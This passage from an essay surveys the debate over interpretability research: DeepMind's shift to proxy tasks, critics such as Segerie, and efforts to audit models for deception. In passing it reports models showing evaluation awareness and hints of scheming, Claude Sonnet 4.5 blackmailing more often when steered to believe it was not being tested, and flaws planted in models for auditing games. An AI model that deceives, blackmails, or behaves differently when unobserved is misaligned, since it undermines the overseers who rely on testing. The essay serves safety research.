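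Other reasons to change were more encouraging. By 2025, leading models showed behaviour that safety researchers could previously only imagine, including evaluation awareness and hints of scheming. Researchers had also become better at planting flaws in models, so they could test their methods against a known answer.

### How proxy tasks work

The team starts with a way research could help advanced AI go well, such as finding out how future models behave when they think nobody is testing them. It then picks a meaningful step towards that, which it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently in tests. Since future models don't exist yet, the team chooses a proxy task on a current one. Its main example is Anthropic's suppression of Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested.

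Researchers can judge a proxy task by asking whether success would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda distinguishes true insights from useful ones. An objective test helps researchers avoid fooling themselves about whether an insight is true, but they can pass it without learning anything that matters for safety.

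A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the proxy could fail to advance the goal, and to replace the proxy if that happens.

One of its examples is a training set in which every item contains the same misleading clue, such as a sign that the model is being trained. Developers cannot remove the clue and must stop the model from learning to rely on it without changing the data. After several other methods failed, researchers supervised by the team succeeded by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

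Proxy tasks can also test understanding. Another group studied what models gain from training in step-by-step reasoning. The largest differences from the original model appeared at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model reconsiders what it has written. The original model could continue such a sentence fairly well but was bad at starting one at the right time. The researchers had the original model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for their explanation.

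The team combines proxy tasks with method minimalism, its rule of trying the simplest methods first. These include prompting, reading the chain of thought, and forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". The team admits that interpretability researchers, including its own members, are biased towards fancy techniques, though every extra layer of complexity adds settings to choose and places for bugs. It would still welcome a highly complex method, including one based on reverse engineering or singular learning theory, if it verifiably worked.

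### How much of the critique did the team accept?

With its change of strategy, the team accepts several of Segerie's objections. It agrees that near-complete reverse engineering is far out of reach and that too much of the field's work is driven by curiosity. It also agrees that researchers should compare their methods with simple alternatives and be able to say how their work would reduce risk. In 2023 Segerie asked DeepMind for a written plan of what its interpretability work was meant to achieve, and the new strategy is much closer to one than anything Shah offered at the time.

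The team rejects Segerie's conclusion that most of these people should do something else. It thinks that experience with model internals and with testing explanations of strange behaviour gives interpretability researchers an advantage on safety problems that others neglect. One commenter was closer to Segerie, arguing that if time is too short to do the real work, researchers should consider activism and policy to gain more time.

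The team did not abandon SAEs either, and still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models invent facts came across features that show whether a model knows anything about the person or thing in a question. Strengthening these features could make the model invent an answer, or say "I don't know" to an easy question. Later that month the team announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of SAEs. The team describes full reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. When it imagines a critic asking whether it is just giving up, it answers, "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes".

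There is no evidence that Segerie's post caused the change. The team thanks many people for making these points earlier, including Casper, Greenblatt, Shah and Potts. It does not name Segerie, though it adds that there were probably others. Casper influenced both Segerie and the team, which may explain the similarity.

Hendrycks thanked Nanda for the announcement, since "most people pivot quietly", but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed a culture of genius worship around Olah for the field's long attachment to the approach. The claim that the outcome was entirely foreseeable goes further than the evidence. Researchers had good reasons to doubt full reverse engineering in 2023, but Segerie himself hadn't foreseen how well SAEs would work.

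### The experiment that began with curiosity

The team's favourite example of pragmatic research, the work on Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic, began with a question rather than a proxy task. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, told the team that someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they tried it, the model blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful along the way, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

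Setting a target could have done damage in this case. If researchers had tried to find the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, they might have found one that just made the model worse, and learned nothing about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Another of Lindsey's projects, which studied what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, ran for a month or two without a clear goal. It then found a direction for that character, which led to practical questions such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate.

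Google DeepMind's team reports all of this itself. It replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and is often the first to examine a new leading model, where there is plenty to find. Most researchers have neither advantage, which is a fair reason to give them different advice. But it also means the best case for pragmatic interpretability is a good case for Ngo's view of science.

Commenters also disagreed about which proxy tasks are informative about future models. One expected that forcing the first words of a model's answer would stop working as models learned to recognise the trick, and preferred artificial models made to resist it. Nanda replied that he would much rather use a real model when it already shows a version of the eventual problem. The disagreement also affects the argument about redundancy, because a simple method can perform best in every comparison on today's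 models and still fail on the future models people are worried about.

### Those who kept the ambitious aim

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. This goal is less demanding than his comparison with an MRI scanner suggests, because a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. Google DeepMind's team could adopt the same goal without changing its methods.

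With 2027 a few weeks away, the public evidence does not show that anyone is close. Anthropic's audits have found real faults in its models, but nobody knows how many they missed. In auditing games, where the answers are known, even the best tools miss many of the planted flaws.

Gao moved in the opposite direction from Nanda. In 2023 Gao was "not optimistic about fully understanding the model". By December 2025, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao was arguing for full understanding as the goal and thought "the reports of AMI's death have been greatly exaggerated" (AMI is ambitious mechanistic interpretability). Part of the reason was new work at OpenAI on models trained with most of their weights at zero. These models have far fewer connections, so their circuits are simpler to trace.

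Google DeepMind's team had already acknowledged some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but it saw no sign that the techniques would become cheap enough for leading models. A company might still learn from a small interpretable model, but the lessons might not apply to its main product.

One reader of Gao's essay pointed out that its main example of a use for full understanding was debugging, and asked what else such understanding would allow people to do. Another disliked arguments about the benefits of something that was probably impossible. A more sympathetic reader was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying complementary approaches, as long as both published their results.

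David Bau, whose group had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, had commented on a draft of the DeepMind team's post. At a workshop that month, the organisers asked for his opinion of it. He responded in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) with the history of glassmaking on the Venetian island of Murano. He said a transformation there in the seventeenth century reminded him of the present moment in interpretability. The story has the same limits as Ngo's examples of electricity and astronomy.

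The ambitious approach had mixed results in 2026. Bushnaq's method of dividing up a model's weights was extended from a small language model to a larger one. But in January a researcher presented a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted. So size isn't the only obstacle, and better tools for large models may leave a more basic problem unsolved.

### Is pragmatic interpretability a trap?

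In a 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh made a different complaint, that pragmatic researchers take on all the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to compete with methods that avoid it. They are slower than people who only want a better score, and they can't pursue understanding for its own sake because the score decides which projects continue. In yogesh's view, the field gradually drops work that taught it something in favor of whatever beat the baseline.

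The blogger yogesh gives the example of Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions of a model's activations may include thoughts the model never had. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description. For these reasons, yogesh thinks the autoencoders may fail both as explanations and as safety tools.

This criticism understates their usefulness, since they helped an auditing agent when other interpretability tools barely helped. It is more convincing as a warning about explanations, and Anthropic's own researchers give a similar warning.

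Google DeepMind's team would reply that its proxy tasks can measure understanding directly, as the experiment with "Wait" did. This works when an explanation leads to a prediction that somebody can test within weeks. Some explanations won't lead to one, at least at first, and a new method may perform worse than prompting for years before it surpasses it. The team accepts that it might miss breakthroughs by relying on proxy tasks.

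The camps also agree on some points. Potts, who defends interpretability in general, wants researchers to look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". Vaintrob wrote *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* to rebut Segerie, but he called Segerie's critique largely good and well argued, and said he would be content if all his own post did was lead people to read it.

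### Who gave way, and on what evidence

| Objection | Who conceded what | Who disputes it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fully explain a large model | Google DeepMind's team calls it far out of reach; Segerie was too pessimistic about finding features | Gao, Bushnaq | SAEs find many features but leave large errors; methods for weights work on small models and are reaching larger ones |
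| Auditing for deception is out of reach | Segerie calls this too strong; Nanda doubts it will ever be highly reliable | Anthropic, in practice | Audits have found unspoken suspicion and small deceptions, but no lasting secret aim |
| Other methods do the job better | Google DeepMind's team tries simple methods first; Segerie is now unsure | Hubinger | Prompts and probes often win; suppressing Sonnet 4.5's suspicion needed its internals |
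| It does not predict future systems | Nobody; Segerie stands by this | Defenders who expect better tools | Persona vectors predict some effects of training, but not the abilities of future models |
| People cannot learn new things from a model's internals | Segerie makes an exception for chess | Schut and colleagues | Four grandmasters improved in a small study without a comparison group |
| It speeds up AI capabilities | Segerie thinks he was probably wrong | Potts counts better models as a benefit | Some new designs drew on induction heads, with modest known effects |
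| It creates false confidence | Nobody; Segerie stands by this | Few dispute the risk | Convincing explanations of random networks; one policy memo |
| Too much research follows curiosity | Google DeepMind's team largely agrees | Ngo, Bau, and in part Lindsey | The Sonnet 4.5 experiment started from curiosity |
| Too many newcomers choose it | Ngo thought this was probably true in 2023 | An organiser of ARENA | Figures from training programmes, which have since broadened their teaching |
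| Coordination should come first | Segerie admitted in 2023 that he had not made the positive case | Ngo | No direct comparison of the two |
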